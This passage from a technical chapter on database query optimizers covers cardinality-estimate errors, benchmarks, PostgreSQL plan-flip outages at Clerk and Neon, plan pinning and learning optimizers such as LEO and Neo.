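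For the clerks in Denver, the query involves tables of employees, departments and jobs, and the search has three rounds:

1. Find the cheapest way to read each table alone.
2. Find the cheapest way to join employees with departments, and employees with jobs. No condition links departments directly to jobs, so the optimizer skips that pair, which would match every department with every job.
3. Add the missing table to each pair, and keep the cheapest complete plan.

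A plan that needs more work now may deliver its rows in an order that avoids a sort later. System R therefore keeps the most efficient plan for each useful order as well as the most efficient plan overall.

In early tests, the optimizer picked the true best plan in a large majority of cases, even though its cost estimates were often wrong in absolute terms. This is possible because an optimizer only needs to rank the plans correctly. If every estimate is half the true cost, the ranking is unchanged.

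### A condition that adds nothing

Errors that affect some plans more than others are more serious, and multiplying fractions is a common way to produce them. Suppose a table lists 1,000,000 cars, of which 5 percent are Hondas and 1 percent are Accords. A user asks for every car whose make is Honda and whose model is Accord, along with the owner's name from a second table. If the two conditions were independent, the number of matching cars would be

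1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 500

But Honda makes every Accord, so every row that meets the second condition also meets the first. The true number is 10,000, twenty times the estimate.

The database can look up each car's owner in an index, which takes 4 units per car, or it can use a *hash join*, a method that later databases added to System R's two. A hash join builds a table in memory, which is then used to look up matching rows directly by a shared value. Here it takes about 20,000 units, nearly all of them for reading the owners' table once, so the number of cars hardly affects the total.

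| Plan | Estimated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Index lookups | 500 × 4 = 2,000 | 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 |
| Hash join | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The optimizer chooses the index lookups because it estimates that they will save nine tenths of the work, but the query takes twice as much work as necessary. The lookups would have been the better choice for fewer than 5,000 cars. The cost formula and the search over plans are both correct here, and the mistake comes entirely from the estimated row count.

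The error can also spread to later estimates. If the query then joined the cars to their repairs and the repairs to the garages, those estimates would also start from 500 cars, and any further errors in the same direction would multiply the first.

### Why the winning estimate is usually too low

Even estimates that are right on average become misleading once an optimizer selects the lowest. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose plan *i* has true cost *c<sub>i</sub>* and estimated cost *c<sub>i</sub>* + *e<sub>i</sub>*, where each error *e<sub>i</sub>* averages zero. The lowest estimate can never be higher than the estimate for any particular plan, including the plan that is truly cheapest. Taking averages gives

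E[min (*c<sub>i</sub>* + *e<sub>i</sub>*)] ≤ min *c<sub>i</sub>*

The left side is strictly smaller whenever the errors can change which plan ranks first. A plan usually ranks first partly because it is efficient and partly because the error in its estimate happened to be favorable, and that error gives no advantage when the database runs the plan.

Suppose ten plans each have a true cost of 100, and the errors in their cost estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 20. The lowest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages about −1.54, so the lowest estimate averages 100 − 1.54 × 20, or about 69. With two plans it would average about 89, and with a hundred, about 50. Considering more plans makes the winning estimate less reliable, even if each individual estimate is as good as before.

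The curse doesn't slow the query in this example, because all the plans are equally good. It slows queries when some plans are harder to estimate than others. Suppose one plan always takes 100 units of time, and the optimizer estimates this exactly. A riskier plan takes 150 units, but its estimate has a standard deviation of 50. The riskier plan will look faster in about 16 percent of cases. If there are ten such plans with independent errors, at least one will look faster in about 82 percent of cases, so the optimizer will usually choose a plan that takes 50 percent longer than the best one.

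In a real database, the errors are correlated and biased. Plans share many of the same row counts, so some errors cancel when the optimizer compares the plans. But the optimizer also multiplies the fractions of rows that meet each condition as if the conditions were independent. When the conditions tend to occur together, this makes its estimates too low, and the underestimate grows with each join.

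### The Join Order Benchmark

Measuring how much these errors matter requires realistic data. Popular database benchmarks generate artificial tables that fit optimizers' assumptions that values are spread evenly and columns are mostly unrelated. For their study in *Query Optimization Through the Looking Glass* (2018), Leis, Radke and colleagues instead used the Internet Movie Database, where columns are often related. French films, for example, tend to have actors born in Paris. The team wrote 113 queries that a film enthusiast might ask, each with 3 to 16 joins, and called the collection the Join Order Benchmark.

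The researchers loaded the data into five systems: the open-source database PostgreSQL, a research system called HyPer, and three commercial products. For every intermediate result of every query, they recorded each system's estimated number of rows and counted the true number. Then they modified PostgreSQL to accept row counts from outside, so they could run the same query twice on the same software, once with the plan chosen from estimates and once with the plan chosen from true counts.

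For single tables, the typical estimate was nearly exact in all five systems. Joins were much harder to estimate. After one join, 16 percent of PostgreSQL's estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, rising to 32 percent after two joins and 52 percent after three. The best commercial system reached 36 percent after three joins. All five systems tended to underestimate. PostgreSQL's estimates could also depend on how the user wrote the query. By reordering tables or conditions, Leis and colleagues got estimates of 3, 9, 128 and 310 rows for a join that produced 2,600.

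The next table compares each query's running time under the plan PostgreSQL chose from its own estimates with its running time under the plan chosen from true row counts.

| Running time with estimates, relative to true counts | Share of queries |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.9 times | 1.8% |
| 0.9 to 1.1 times | 38% |
| 1.1 to 2 times | 25% |
| 2 to 10 times | 25% |
| 10 to 100 times | 5.3% |
| More than 100 times | 5.3% |

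So about two thirds of the queries took less than twice as long as necessary, despite very poor estimates. In *Still Asking*, a retrospective on the project, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025) reported that roughly 10 percent of queries failed to finish in any reasonable time, and blamed misestimated cardinalities.

Most of these failures occurred because PostgreSQL estimated very few rows and chose a nested-loop join without an index, which compares every row on one side with every row on the other. If both sides grow tenfold, the work grows a hundredfold, whereas a hash join's work grows only about tenfold. But PostgreSQL compared single cost figures, so it would choose a nested loop with an estimated cost of 1,000,000 over a hash join at 1,000,001. Like the risky plans above, that choice risks an enormous slowdown for a tiny possible speedup.

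Leis and colleagues switched off nested-loop joins without indexes. Every query then finished, and none ran slower than before. They also added a change from the next version of PostgreSQL, which lets a hash table grow while the query runs instead of fixing its size from the cardinality estimate. After both changes, fewer than 4 percent of queries took more than twice as long as they would have with true row counts, even though the estimates were no more accurate.

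Adding options made the optimizer less safe, just as removing one had made it safer. When the team indexed all the columns that link one table to another, queries generally ran much faster because much better plans were available. But the optimizer often failed to find the best ones, and about 40 percent of queries took at least twice as long as they would have with true counts. The average gap in plan cost between using estimates and using true counts widened from 13 percent to a factor of 2.2. A few individual indexes made the average plan slightly worse. SATzilla's builders dropped two of their seven solvers because of the same weakness, but here the extra options were usually worth having.

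Two PostgreSQL queries show how low estimates can lead an optimizer to a poor plan. Both retrieve the ratings and release dates of films, one for American production companies and the other for German ones. PostgreSQL correctly estimated that there were over eight times as many American companies, yet it chose the same plan for both queries. The plan's cost was 35 percent higher than that of the best plan for the American query and about three times that of the best plan for the German query. A better plan for the German query would have started with the short list of German companies, but PostgreSQL underestimated the sizes of several larger combinations of tables so badly that it ranked them as smaller than that list and built its plan around them.

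Fixing one error can also expose another. PostgreSQL estimates the size of a join partly from the number of distinct values in each column, which it often undercounts in large tables. When Leis and colleagues supplied the correct numbers, the join estimates became less scattered but fell even further below the true sizes, because the undercounts had been partly offsetting another error.

### How much the cost formula matters

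PostgreSQL's cost model, the code that turns row counts into estimates of the work a plan requires, runs to more than 4,000 lines. Leis and colleagues compared it with a simple formula based on little more than the number of rows passing through each operation. With true row counts and all the data in memory, plans chosen by the formula ran 34 percent faster on average than plans chosen by PostgreSQL's model. Adjusting PostgreSQL's model for data held in memory worked slightly better, making plans 41 percent faster. Correcting the row counts made far more difference than either change.

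The cost model mattered more when data was read from disk than from memory, though row counts still mattered most. When the team forced PostgreSQL to read from magnetic disks, its predictions of running time were off by about a factor of ten on average, even with true row counts. Giving scattered reads more weight in the model sped up about 63 percent of queries but significantly slowed 35 percent.

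The 2025 retrospective upholds that ranking of causes but cautions that the numbers may not hold for other queries. One of its authors wrote the benchmark queries by hand as an undergraduate, and the team does not claim that they represent real users' queries. They are simple, with no subqueries or grouping. Even the tendency to estimate too low may partly reflect how the queries were written, since on SQLStorm, a newer and much larger benchmark, optimizers tend to estimate too high as the number of joins grows.

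A harder version of the film benchmark suggests that the cost model is responsible for more of the poor plan choices. In *JOB-COMPLEX*, Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues (2025) rewrote 30 of the original queries to include things real users do, such as joining tables on text columns or comparing two columns of the same table. They ran about 200 different plans for each query and treated the fastest as the optimum. PostgreSQL 16 took 594 seconds to run the 30 queries, compared with 53 seconds for the fastest plans, a ratio of 11.13. The ratio on the original benchmark was 1.99.

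PostgreSQL's cardinality errors were in roughly the same range on both benchmarks, so Wehrstein and colleagues conclude that row-count errors cannot explain the whole difference and that cost models handle these joins poorly. This is plausible, because comparing text takes more work than comparing numbers. But they compared the errors only for each query's final result. The optimizer's choice depends on all the intermediate results, where the errors could differ greatly even if the final ones are similar. A more direct test would be to give PostgreSQL the true counts and see how much of the elevenfold gap remained. Even the best cost model that used machine learning left a gap of about eightfold.

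### Deciding when to stop planning

Planning takes time, so finding the best plan isn't worthwhile if it takes longer than running a mediocre one. For a thirty-table query in which any table can join any other, dynamic programming still has to consider more than a billion sets of tables. Optimizers therefore limit their search, usually with simple rules that their developers wrote.

When a query combines 12 or more tables, or items that act as tables, PostgreSQL switches to a genetic algorithm, which the blog post *All Your GUCs in a Row* explains (a GUC is a PostgreSQL setting). The algorithm writes each join order as a string. For example, 4-1-3-2 means that the database joins table 4 to table 1, then adds table 3 and then table 2. The algorithm starts with random strings, estimates how much work each would take, discards the worst, and combines pieces of the survivors into new ones. After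 a set number of rounds, the string with the lowest estimate of all those tried becomes the plan. PostgreSQL makes these estimates with the same code it uses for smaller queries, but it samples the possible join orders instead of covering them all.

The sampling uses a fixed random seed, so the same query with the same statistics gets the same plan. A small change to the query or the statistics can produce an entirely different plan, and PostgreSQL's description of the plan doesn't show which search produced it. The post recommends leaving the genetic search on, because it keeps the server from spending minutes planning a thirty-table query. It also recommends raising the threshold on modern hardware, because the default of 12 dates from when computers were much slower.

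PostgreSQL's developers have discussed replacing the genetic search since at least 2021. In December 2025, Chengpeng Yan proposed an alternative in *Add a greedy join search algorithm to handle large join problems*. This method repeatedly picks the join that appears to need the least work at that moment. Tomas Vondra, another PostgreSQL developer, tested it on 99 queries from a standard benchmark, with settings that sent every join to the method being tested. Planning all the queries in six configurations took 8 seconds with the exhaustive search, 20 with the genetic search and 5 with the greedy one. The genetic search was slower than the exhaustive one because its fixed overhead outweighs the time it saves on small joins. These results are weak evidence about thirty-table queries, where the savings would be much larger.

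Vondra then ran the plans. On the smaller of two data sets, with the data already in memory and no parallel processing, the complete run took 784 seconds with exhaustive search, 369 with genetic search and 1,097 with greedy search. Exhaustive search had found the lowest estimated costs, but genetic search, which used a random sample of join orders, led to less than half the total running time. A few very slow queries can dominate such a total, so it does not show that sampling is generally better. Leis and colleagues found the reverse in the Join Order Benchmark. With PostgreSQL's estimates and all the indexes, the plans from exhaustive search cost at worst 35 times the optimum, whereas the best of 1,000 random plans could cost 3,303 times the optimum. Thorough search usually produces better plans even when the estimates are poor, but it guarantees only the lowest estimated cost.

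Another rule determines whether PostgreSQL makes a new plan when a query is repeated. Programs often send the same query many times with different values, such as a search for cars of the make a customer has selected. PostgreSQL can make a *custom plan* for each value or reuse a *generic plan* that works for any value. By default, according to its *PREPARE* manual page, it makes custom plans for the first five executions and averages their estimated costs. It then creates a generic plan and compares its estimated cost with that average. It uses the generic plan from then on unless the estimated cost is so much higher that making a new plan each time seems worthwhile.

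This saves work when all values are about equally common. But suppose the car table has 20 makes, one of which accounts for 400,000 of the million cars. A generic plan assumes about 50,000 cars for any make. If the first five customers all choose the popular make, the database will estimate that their custom plans take more work than the generic plan, but only because the generic plan assumes fewer rows. The rule compares only these estimates and doesn't take into account how long the queries took. Administrators can force either kind of plan instead.

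Microsoft's SQL Server uses a more general stopping rule. It ends the search early if it finds a plan with a low enough estimated cost or reaches a limit on optimization steps, which varies by query. Because the limit is set in steps rather than seconds, a busy server does not by itself cut the search short. SQL Server records the reason for stopping in the plan, where an administrator can see whether the optimizer reached the limit.

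Limits on planning can cause bad plans. Dalibo, a French company that supports PostgreSQL users, investigated a customer's query that took 89 seconds right after a batch job of the kind often run overnight, but less than a millisecond when run again (Dalibo, 2026). The database had switched to a different plan for the same query, which is called a *plan flip*, even though the data and the stored statistics had not changed between the two runs.

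Dalibo traced the change of plan to a limit on how much the optimizer may read when checking its statistics. The slow plan was a merge join, which can stop early if the values in one table end before those in the other begin. Judging by the stored statistics, this would happen almost at once. PostgreSQL may check such statistics by looking up the actual lowest or highest value in the index, but the batch job had left the start of the index full of entries for deleted rows. Reading through such entries used to make planning extremely slow in some cases, so in 2022 the developers made the optimizer stop this check after 100 pages. Here it reached the limit, relied on the outdated statistics, and estimated the merge join's cost at about 17,000. Running the query then cleared away many of the dead entries. On the second attempt the check succeeded, the merge join's estimated cost rose, and PostgreSQL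 chose a nested-loop join with an estimated cost of about 544,000.

The plan that took 89 seconds therefore had an estimate about thirty times lower than that of the plan that finished almost instantly. Dalibo inferred this explanation from the two plans, checked that the arithmetic was consistent with it, and wrote a script that reproduces the change of plan. The 100-page limit is still reasonable, because without it the optimizer could have spent a long time reading dead entries before the query started.

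### What an optimizer guarantees

Despite all these mistakes, the queries returned the right rows, because an optimizer forms its alternatives with rules that preserve the result. For example, joining A to B gives the same rows as joining B to A, and removing the cars that are not Hondas gives the same result before a join as after it. If every rule preserves the result, so does any sequence of rules. Developers can therefore check a few hundred rules instead of millions of plans, which partly answers the worry from the online reading group on Bostrom's book that nobody can check every combination of a system's actions.

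Equivalent plans have to agree only on what the query specifies. SQL treats a result as unordered unless the user asks for an order, so two plans may list the same rows in different orders. If a user asks for any ten Hondas, two plans may return different cars, and both will be correct.

Optimizers also have bugs. A faulty rule or join implementation can drop rows or add false ones. Testers look for these bugs by running a query in two forms that should give the same answer and comparing the results. But ordinary database results don't come with certificates like those SAT solvers produce, so a user who receives 9,990 Accords has no quick way to discover that ten are missing. Users have to rely on the developers having written the rules correctly.

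No comparable guarantee covers running time. The estimated cost is a prediction, and the database does not stop a query that exceeds it. PostgreSQL sets no time limit on queries by default, although an administrator can set one that the optimizer cannot change. Some systems build limits into the optimizer itself. According to Tian, the developers of SCOPE, Microsoft's internal system for very large data sets, wrote rules to prevent runaway jobs. One rule forbids plans that pair every row of one table with every row of another, and a second limits how many rows a join may produce for each matching value.

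Tian reports that query optimization in industry has shifted from trying to always find the best plan to avoiding really bad ones. Many databases now revise parts of a plan while it runs, for example by changing the join method when more rows arrive than expected. This can speed up a single query that started with a bad plan, but queries share processors, memory and disks, so a slow enough plan can delay all the others even when it returns the correct rows.

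## The Clerk outage of February 2026

Clerk handles sign-ins for other businesses' websites and apps. On February 19, 2026, PostgreSQL switched to a slow plan for one of Clerk's queries, though nobody had changed the query, and Clerk ended up rejecting more than 95 percent of the requests it received. Clerk's *Postmortem* (2026) gives the cause and a timeline.

The outage began at 16:11 UTC, after PostgreSQL automatically refreshed its statistics on a table. Clerk's engineers were on a call within minutes. They first suspected a customer that was sending far more traffic than usual, but blocking it at 16:35 didn't help. By 16:50 they had worked out that the customer's software was resending failed requests, so the extra traffic was a result of the outage. An automatic backup for keeping users signed in had not started, because Clerk had designed it for a database that was offline, and this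 one was still running, though very slowly. At 17:08 the engineers switched on a newer backup by hand. Many people could then resume using apps that rely on Clerk, though new sign-ins still failed.

At 17:25, 74 minutes after the trouble began, the engineers identified the changed plan as the cause. Two minutes later they ran ANALYZE, the PostgreSQL command that recomputes statistics, and the old plan came back. The database was healthy by 17:43, after 92 minutes in all.

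### How a sample can miss 17,000 rows

The faulty statistic was the share of rows in which one column was NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value. The true share was 99.9996 percent, but ANALYZE reads only a random sample of a large table. This time every sampled value was NULL, so PostgreSQL recorded the share as 100 percent. The planner, PostgreSQL's query optimizer, then estimated that one part of the query would produce no rows, when it actually produced more than 17,000. Clerk has not published the two plans, but an estimate of no rows makes work that a plan repeats for every row appear to take almost no time.

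A miss like this can be likely. A setting called the statistics target controls the sample size. Each unit of it stands for 300 rows, as Rouhaud (2020) explained in *Re*, a reply on a PostgreSQL mailing list. If a fraction *p* of rows is not NULL, a random sample of *n* rows misses every non-NULL row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For Clerk's column, *p* was 0.000004.

| Statistics target | Rows sampled | Non-NULL values found, on average | Chance of finding none |
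|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the default) | 30,000 | 0.12 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 10,000 (the maximum) | 3,000,000 | 12 | about 6 in a million |

At the default sample size, ANALYZE would miss every non-NULL value about nine times out of ten. The query should then have had the bad plan most of the time, and rerunning ANALYZE once would probably not have fixed it. But the query had evidently been running well, and the first rerun did fix it. Either Clerk was already sampling more rows than the default, or an unlucky sample does not fully explain the bad plan.

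If the 17,000 non-NULL rows are 0.0004 percent of the table, the table has about 4 billion rows. From a sample of 30,000 rows, PostgreSQL would estimate zero non-NULL values if it found none and about 140,000 if it found one, so its estimate is either zero or at least eight times too high.

According to PostgreSQL's *ANALYZE* manual page, sampled statistics vary slightly from run to run even if the table stays the same, and in rare cases this changes a query plan. The page recommends a larger sample, which takes proportionally more time and space. Clerk enlarged the sample for this table right after the incident, and that evening it rewrote the query to make its plan predictable. The rewrite is probably more dependable, since even a sample ten times the default size would miss every non-NULL value 30 percent of the time.

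### From a slow query to an outage

Suppose a query runs 1,000 times a second on a server with 32 processors, and each run takes 1 millisecond of processor time. One processor could handle this load. If a new plan goes through 17,000 rows at 0.01 milliseconds each, each run takes 170 milliseconds, and keeping up would require 170 processors. The server can finish only about 190 runs a second, so the queue grows by more than 800 runs every second. Unrelated queries have to wait too.

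Each unfinished query also holds a connection to the database, and a server accepts only a limited number of connections. Each of OpenAI's PostgreSQL servers allows 5,000, and *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026) reports past incidents in which surges of connections reached this limit. At Clerk, requests piled up in the software in front of the database, and that software eventually rejected most of them with error code 429, "too many requests".

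Software that gets no answer often tries again, which adds work when the server can least handle it. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients give up on a request after 9 seconds and retry up to three times. In the simulation, arrivals rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds, then returned to 9.5, but the queue was still full 600 seconds later. With about 100 requests waiting, a new one takes about 10 seconds to reach the front. By then its sender has given up and sent another copy, so the server spends almost all its time on abandoned requests. Cutting arrivals to 8 a second drained the queue quickly.

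Zhang describes the same cycle at OpenAI, where a surge of expensive joins can start it. One query that joined 12 tables caused several serious incidents. Retries probably worsened Clerk's outage too, but they don't seem to have kept it going. The database recovered within 16 minutes of returning to its old query plan, although by then Clerk had moved some of the load to its backup.

### Was the plan flip the root cause?

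Christofides and Samokhvalov, who host the podcast Postgres FM and run companies that sell PostgreSQL tools, discussed the outage about two weeks later. Samokhvalov called Clerk's analysis "halfway done". A planner is supposed to change plans when the data change, so calling a plan flip the root cause doesn't answer the more useful questions of why the plan flipped when it did and why nothing stopped one slow query from taking down the whole service.

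Samokhvalov would look first at whether Clerk had set time limits on queries, and then at how often PostgreSQL refreshed the table's statistics. By default, PostgreSQL refreshes them after about 10 percent of the table has changed, which is 400 million changes for a table of 4 billion rows. Refreshing them more often would keep them closer to the data, but it would not fix a sample that is too small, and each refresh could draw another bad sample.

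Another possible cause is the planner's setting for how much longer a scattered read takes than a sequential one, which is 4 by default. Samokhvalov has seen databases where, because of this default, the planner rated reading an entire table as only slightly slower than using an index. A little more data then made it switch to reading the entire table, and the service went down. Vondra's tests suggest that 4 is realistic, or even too low. Christofides replied that safety matters more here than realism. Apps rarely need a large part of a table, so it makes sense to set the number low enough that the planner almost never chooses to read a whole table, even when its row estimates are poor.

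Christofides also suggested an index that covers only the rows where the column is not NULL. It would be tiny compared with the table and fit the query so well that the planner would almost certainly use it, even if the statistics came from an unlucky sample. But neither host had seen Clerk's query plans, settings or PostgreSQL version, so they could only suggest where to look.

Clerk's planned repairs went beyond the flip itself to include a backup that starts after any kind of failure and a check of its other queries for the same weakness. Clerk also wants an alert for plan flips, which PostgreSQL does not provide by itself. Fittl's *Postgres Plan Monitoring and Management in Practice* presents an add-on, pg_stat_plans, that records which plans each query has used, how often, and how long they took. Samokhvalov proposes warning of a flip in advance by watching for a second-best plan whose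 estimated cost is close to the chosen plan's. Christofides expects too many false alarms, since most plan changes are harmless or helpful. After another outage on March 10, Clerk moved most of its engineers to reliability work, according to its *Postmortem* (2026) on that incident.

### Neon's idle machines

A plan flip can also do damage by stopping a routine job. Neon rents out PostgreSQL databases and saves money by suspending machines that customers aren't using. To find idle machines, it runs a query on a table with tens of millions of rows in its own PostgreSQL database. On May 16, 2025, the planner began using the wrong index for this query (Bojin and Sherman, 2025, *Delayed Start Compute Operations*). Running times rose from a few hundred milliseconds to over 100 seconds, and the job could no longer suspend any machines.

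Neon normally suspends about 10 machines a second. If customers kept waking machines at the same rate, the total would have grown by 600 a minute. It reached about 8,000 in a cluster planned for 6,000, according to Sharnoff and Bojin (2025), in *Postmortem*. The machines used up all the network addresses in two of the cluster's three address ranges, so customers could not create databases or wake sleeping ones. Databases that were already running were unaffected. Neon needed about three and a half hours to restore the cluster fully. (A second outage three days later came from a network setting, not from the planner.)

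Running ANALYZE restored the old plan here too, and Neon rewrote the query to force the planner to handle the expensive part separately. When Bojin and Sherman wrote their account, the company still didn't know exactly what had triggered the change of plan. Each of its regions has its own database and planner, and at first only one region had switched plans.

Neither company reported a wrong answer from its database, and both planners chose from a closed set of valid plans. The harm still spread to people who had no connection with the query. Pingoru's *Upstream Authentication Provider Outage* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks outages, shows that Draftbit, one of Clerk's customers, could not authenticate requests until Clerk recovered. The optimization was therefore not benign in the sense used here, although the planner was wrong only about speed. A closed set of options limits what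 a program can choose, but the program's objective may not account for how other systems depend on the result.

Neon's surplus machines piled up because the planner's cost estimate covered only the work of running the query and left out what would happen if the query ran late. The result looks a little like the resource-grabbing that Bostrom warned about, but the cause was different, since the planner gained nothing from the extra machines.

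### Time limits and budgets

Operators can limit the resources a query uses, whatever its plan. A statement timeout cancels any query that runs longer than a set time. Samokhvalov recommends 10 seconds for databases behind apps whose users expect pages to load almost at once.

Even a 10-second timeout may be too long. Van Wiggeren's *When the Postgres query planner goes rogue* describes a customer of the database company PlanetScale that had this limit. The planner stopped using an index for one query, and its running time rose from milliseconds to the full 10 seconds. Processor use jumped from 20 to 100 percent, and queries began to fail. With such a timeout, a query that normally takes 10 milliseconds can run a thousand times as long before it is stopped without returning a result.

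The customer recovered by setting a strict resource budget for the faulty query. Such a budget caps what a chosen group of queries may consume. PlanetScale's software then killed every attempt to run the query, and the other queries returned to normal. Van Wiggeren is describing his own company's product, but OpenAI uses a similar method. Zhang reports that OpenAI's engineers limit the rate of requests at several points, can block a single query completely, and keep low-priority work on separate servers.

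Blocking a query also disables whatever depends on it. If every sign-in at Clerk needed the slow query, blocking it would have relieved the database, but nobody could have signed in.

### Hints, pins and plan advice

Operators can also restrict the planner's choice. They can give it a hint, which specifies part of the plan, such as which index to use, or *pin* a query to a plan that has worked well. Oracle and SQL Server have offered both for years.

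SQL Server can also do the pinning itself. Since the 2017 version, it has been able to compare the processor time of a query's new plan with that recorded for an earlier plan. If the new plan is clearly worse, the server goes back to the last good one, checks whether this helped, and unpins it if it did not. An administrator has to turn the feature on. It relies on measurements instead of estimates, so it is not vulnerable to bad statistics in the same way, but some queries have to run slowly before it can react. The feature would have suited Clerk's query well, because the query ran constantly and had a good earlier plan.

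PostgreSQL long left hints to outside add-ons, and some users still object to having them in the main project. Version 19, released on November 19, 2026, includes the pg_plan_advice extension (PostgreSQL, 2026). It describes a finished plan in a short text that covers choices such as the order of joins and the method for each. A user can give all or part of this text back to the planner to get the same choices again. A companion extension stores the text and applies it whenever the query runs again, so the application doesn't have to change. Robert Haas, who developed the extensions, called them "version 1.0 technology" in a March 2026 post, *pg_plan_advice*.

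According to PostgreSQL's *pg_plan_advice* manual page, plan advice works by ruling plans out, so the result is always one that the planner would have considered anyway. Bad advice can make a query very slow, but it can't force a plan that the planner classifies as returning wrong rows. In the note that accompanied the code, reproduced in *Waiting for PostgreSQL 19*, Haas wrote that the planner "cannot reverse course without authorization" once a user has fixed a choice, and warned that "terrible outcomes are possible".

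Pinning a plan is risky because a fixed plan cannot improve when the data change. In the search for Accords, an index lookup costs 4 units per car and a hash join costs about 20,000 units in total. With 1,000 Accords, the lookups cost 4,000 units, so pinning that plan looks sensible. If the number of Accords grows to 50,000, the pinned plan costs 200,000 units, ten times as much as the hash join. A planner with accurate estimates would have switched at about 5,000 Accords. The PostgreSQL manual page for the companion extension, *pg_stash_advice*, calls the ability to change plans "a feature, not a bug" and recommends fixing only the parts of a plan that need it.

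One query may also need different plans for different values. Fittl shows a query that took 0.05 milliseconds for one customer's server and 539 for another's. In the slow case, the planner estimated about 9,500 matching rows, chose a different index, and discarded nearly 3 million rows to find one. Pinning the fast plan would have helped there. But if a service has both tiny and enormous customers, the best plan for the same query may differ between them, and stored advice applies to every customer alike.

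Samokhvalov would pin a plan only during an emergency, until engineers find a permanent fix, because someone has to maintain every pin. Christofides would consider permanent pins for the 15 or 20 queries that a company like Clerk needs for every request, and would accept slightly slower queries on average. A pinned plan usually gets worse gradually as the data grow, which gives engineers time to replace it during working hours.

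## Query optimizers that learn

Engineers at Clerk and Neon had to track down their slow plans themselves, because a standard optimizer never compares its estimates with what happened when the query ran. As a result, it can repeat the same mistake a thousand times a second. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to build optimizers that learn from experience.

One early example is LEO, short for "learning optimizer", an IBM prototype based on the company's DB2 database. Stillger, Lohman and colleagues (2001), in *LEO*, describe a loop of four steps:

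1. LEO saves each plan along with the estimated number of rows at every step.
2. While the query runs, counters record the actual numbers.
3. A background program compares the two and calculates a correction factor for each estimate that was off by more than 5 percent.
4. When a later query uses the same condition, the optimizer multiplies its estimate by the correction factor.

The new factor is

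actual fraction × old factor / old estimate

Suppose the stored statistics imply that 25 percent of products cost less than $100, and an earlier correction factor of 2 has raised the estimate to 50 percent. If the true share is 60 percent, the new factor is 0.6 × 2 / 0.5, or 2.4. LEO applies it to the original 25 percent and gets 60 percent. It never overwrites the original statistics, so an administrator can switch the learning off and get the old optimizer back.

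Counting the rows added less than 5 percent to running times, and some of the new plans ran up to 14 times faster. Stillger and colleagues measured these speedups on test databases whose contents changed a great deal, so fresh statistics alone might explain part of the gain.

LEO can count only the rows that a plan reads. A merge join, for example, stops when it reaches the end of either table, so LEO doesn't count the rest of the other table. Oracle, whose database has a similar feature called statistics feedback, notes that the row counts the feature can observe depend on the shape of the plan. This is a problem when the optimizer compares a plan that has run with one that has not.

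### Fleeing from knowledge to ignorance

Suppose a user asks for Honda Accords with a particular engine that only Honda uses. The table again has 1,000,000 cars, of which 5 percent are Hondas, 1 percent are Accords and 2 percent have that engine. One index is sorted by make and model, and another by make and engine. The database can use either index to find the cars that meet two of the conditions, then read each car's row to check the third.

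| Index | Rows to read, first estimate | Estimate after the first plan has run | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make and model | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Make and engine | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The optimizer correctly starts with the make-and-model index, which it estimates will require reading 500 rows. When the query runs, it records that this plan actually reads 10,000. It has no new information about the other index, whose estimate of 1,000 rows is still twenty times too low. The correct observation therefore makes the optimizer switch to a worse plan, which reads 20,000 rows.

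An optimizer often prefers the plans it knows least about, because it assumes that query conditions are independent and so underestimates the work those plans require. Markl, Megiddo and colleagues call this "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance" in *Consistently Estimating the Selectivity of Conjuncts of Predicates* (2005). The optimizer's curse has a similar effect, because learning corrects underestimates only for plans that have already run.

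With two plans, the optimizer runs the second one once, learns that it reads 20,000 rows, and goes back to the first. With millions of plans, it may have to try many bad ones before it returns to a good one. It may also miss the best plan. If the estimate for an excellent plan is too high, the optimizer never runs it and so never corrects the estimate.

Markl and colleagues proposed a partial remedy based on *maximum entropy*, which means using everything the statistics show and assuming as little as possible about the rest. Suppose 10 percent of rows meet condition A, 20 percent meet B and 25 percent meet C. The database also knows that 5 percent meet both A and B, and 3 percent meet both A and C. There are two simple ways to estimate how many meet all three:

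- (A and B) × C = 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25 percent
- (A and C) × B = 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.6 percent

An optimizer that used a different formula for each plan would compare contradictory estimates. Among the rows that meet A, half also meet B and 30 percent also meet C, so maximum entropy gives a single estimate of 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 1.5 percent. Using this estimate for every plan makes the comparison consistent, but it cannot reveal a relationship that nobody has measured. In the car example, the optimizer would still assume that make and engine were unrelated.

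Perron, Shang and colleagues (2019) tested how much trouble partial corrections cause in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Re-optimization*. They ran slow queries from the Join Order Benchmark in PostgreSQL, found the lowest step in each plan whose row estimate was off by more than a factor of 32, corrected that step and everything below it, and let PostgreSQL plan the query again. They repeated this until no large errors remained. Conditions were ideal for learning because the query never changed and the corrections were exact, but one query still ran 24 times before PostgreSQL found an efficient plan. For two others, PostgreSQL found good plans after a few corrections, but further corrections led it to choose plans several times slower than the best.

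The same researchers supplied the true row counts for every join of up to three tables, but the benchmark as a whole ran hardly any faster. It became noticeably faster only when they also supplied the counts for joins of four tables. They had more success when they stopped a query whose row count turned out to be badly wrong and replanned the rest. In a simulation, this cut the total time for the 20 longest queries by 27 percent, but one short query that had originally taken only about 10 milliseconds became more than 100 times slower.

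### Replacing the optimizer or steering it

LEO only corrects the optimizer's row counts, whereas Neo replaces nearly the whole optimizer. In *Neo*, Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict a query's running time from a complete or partly built plan. Neo uses these predictions to search for a plan, extending the most promising partial plans first. It chooses the order of the joins, the method for each join, and whether to read a table through an index. The design resembles that of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go by combining a search over moves with a network that evaluates positions.

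An untrained network would choose many terrible plans, which take the longest to run. Neo therefore first learns from plans that PostgreSQL's optimizer made for a sample of queries. It then makes its own plans, records how long they take, and retrains the network on the results. Starting from PostgreSQL's plans cut the training time from days or weeks to a few hours. After training, Neo performed about as well as the optimizers of Oracle and Microsoft on those companies' own databases, and sometimes better. But it handled only fairly simple queries, and what it learned about one database did not carry over to another.

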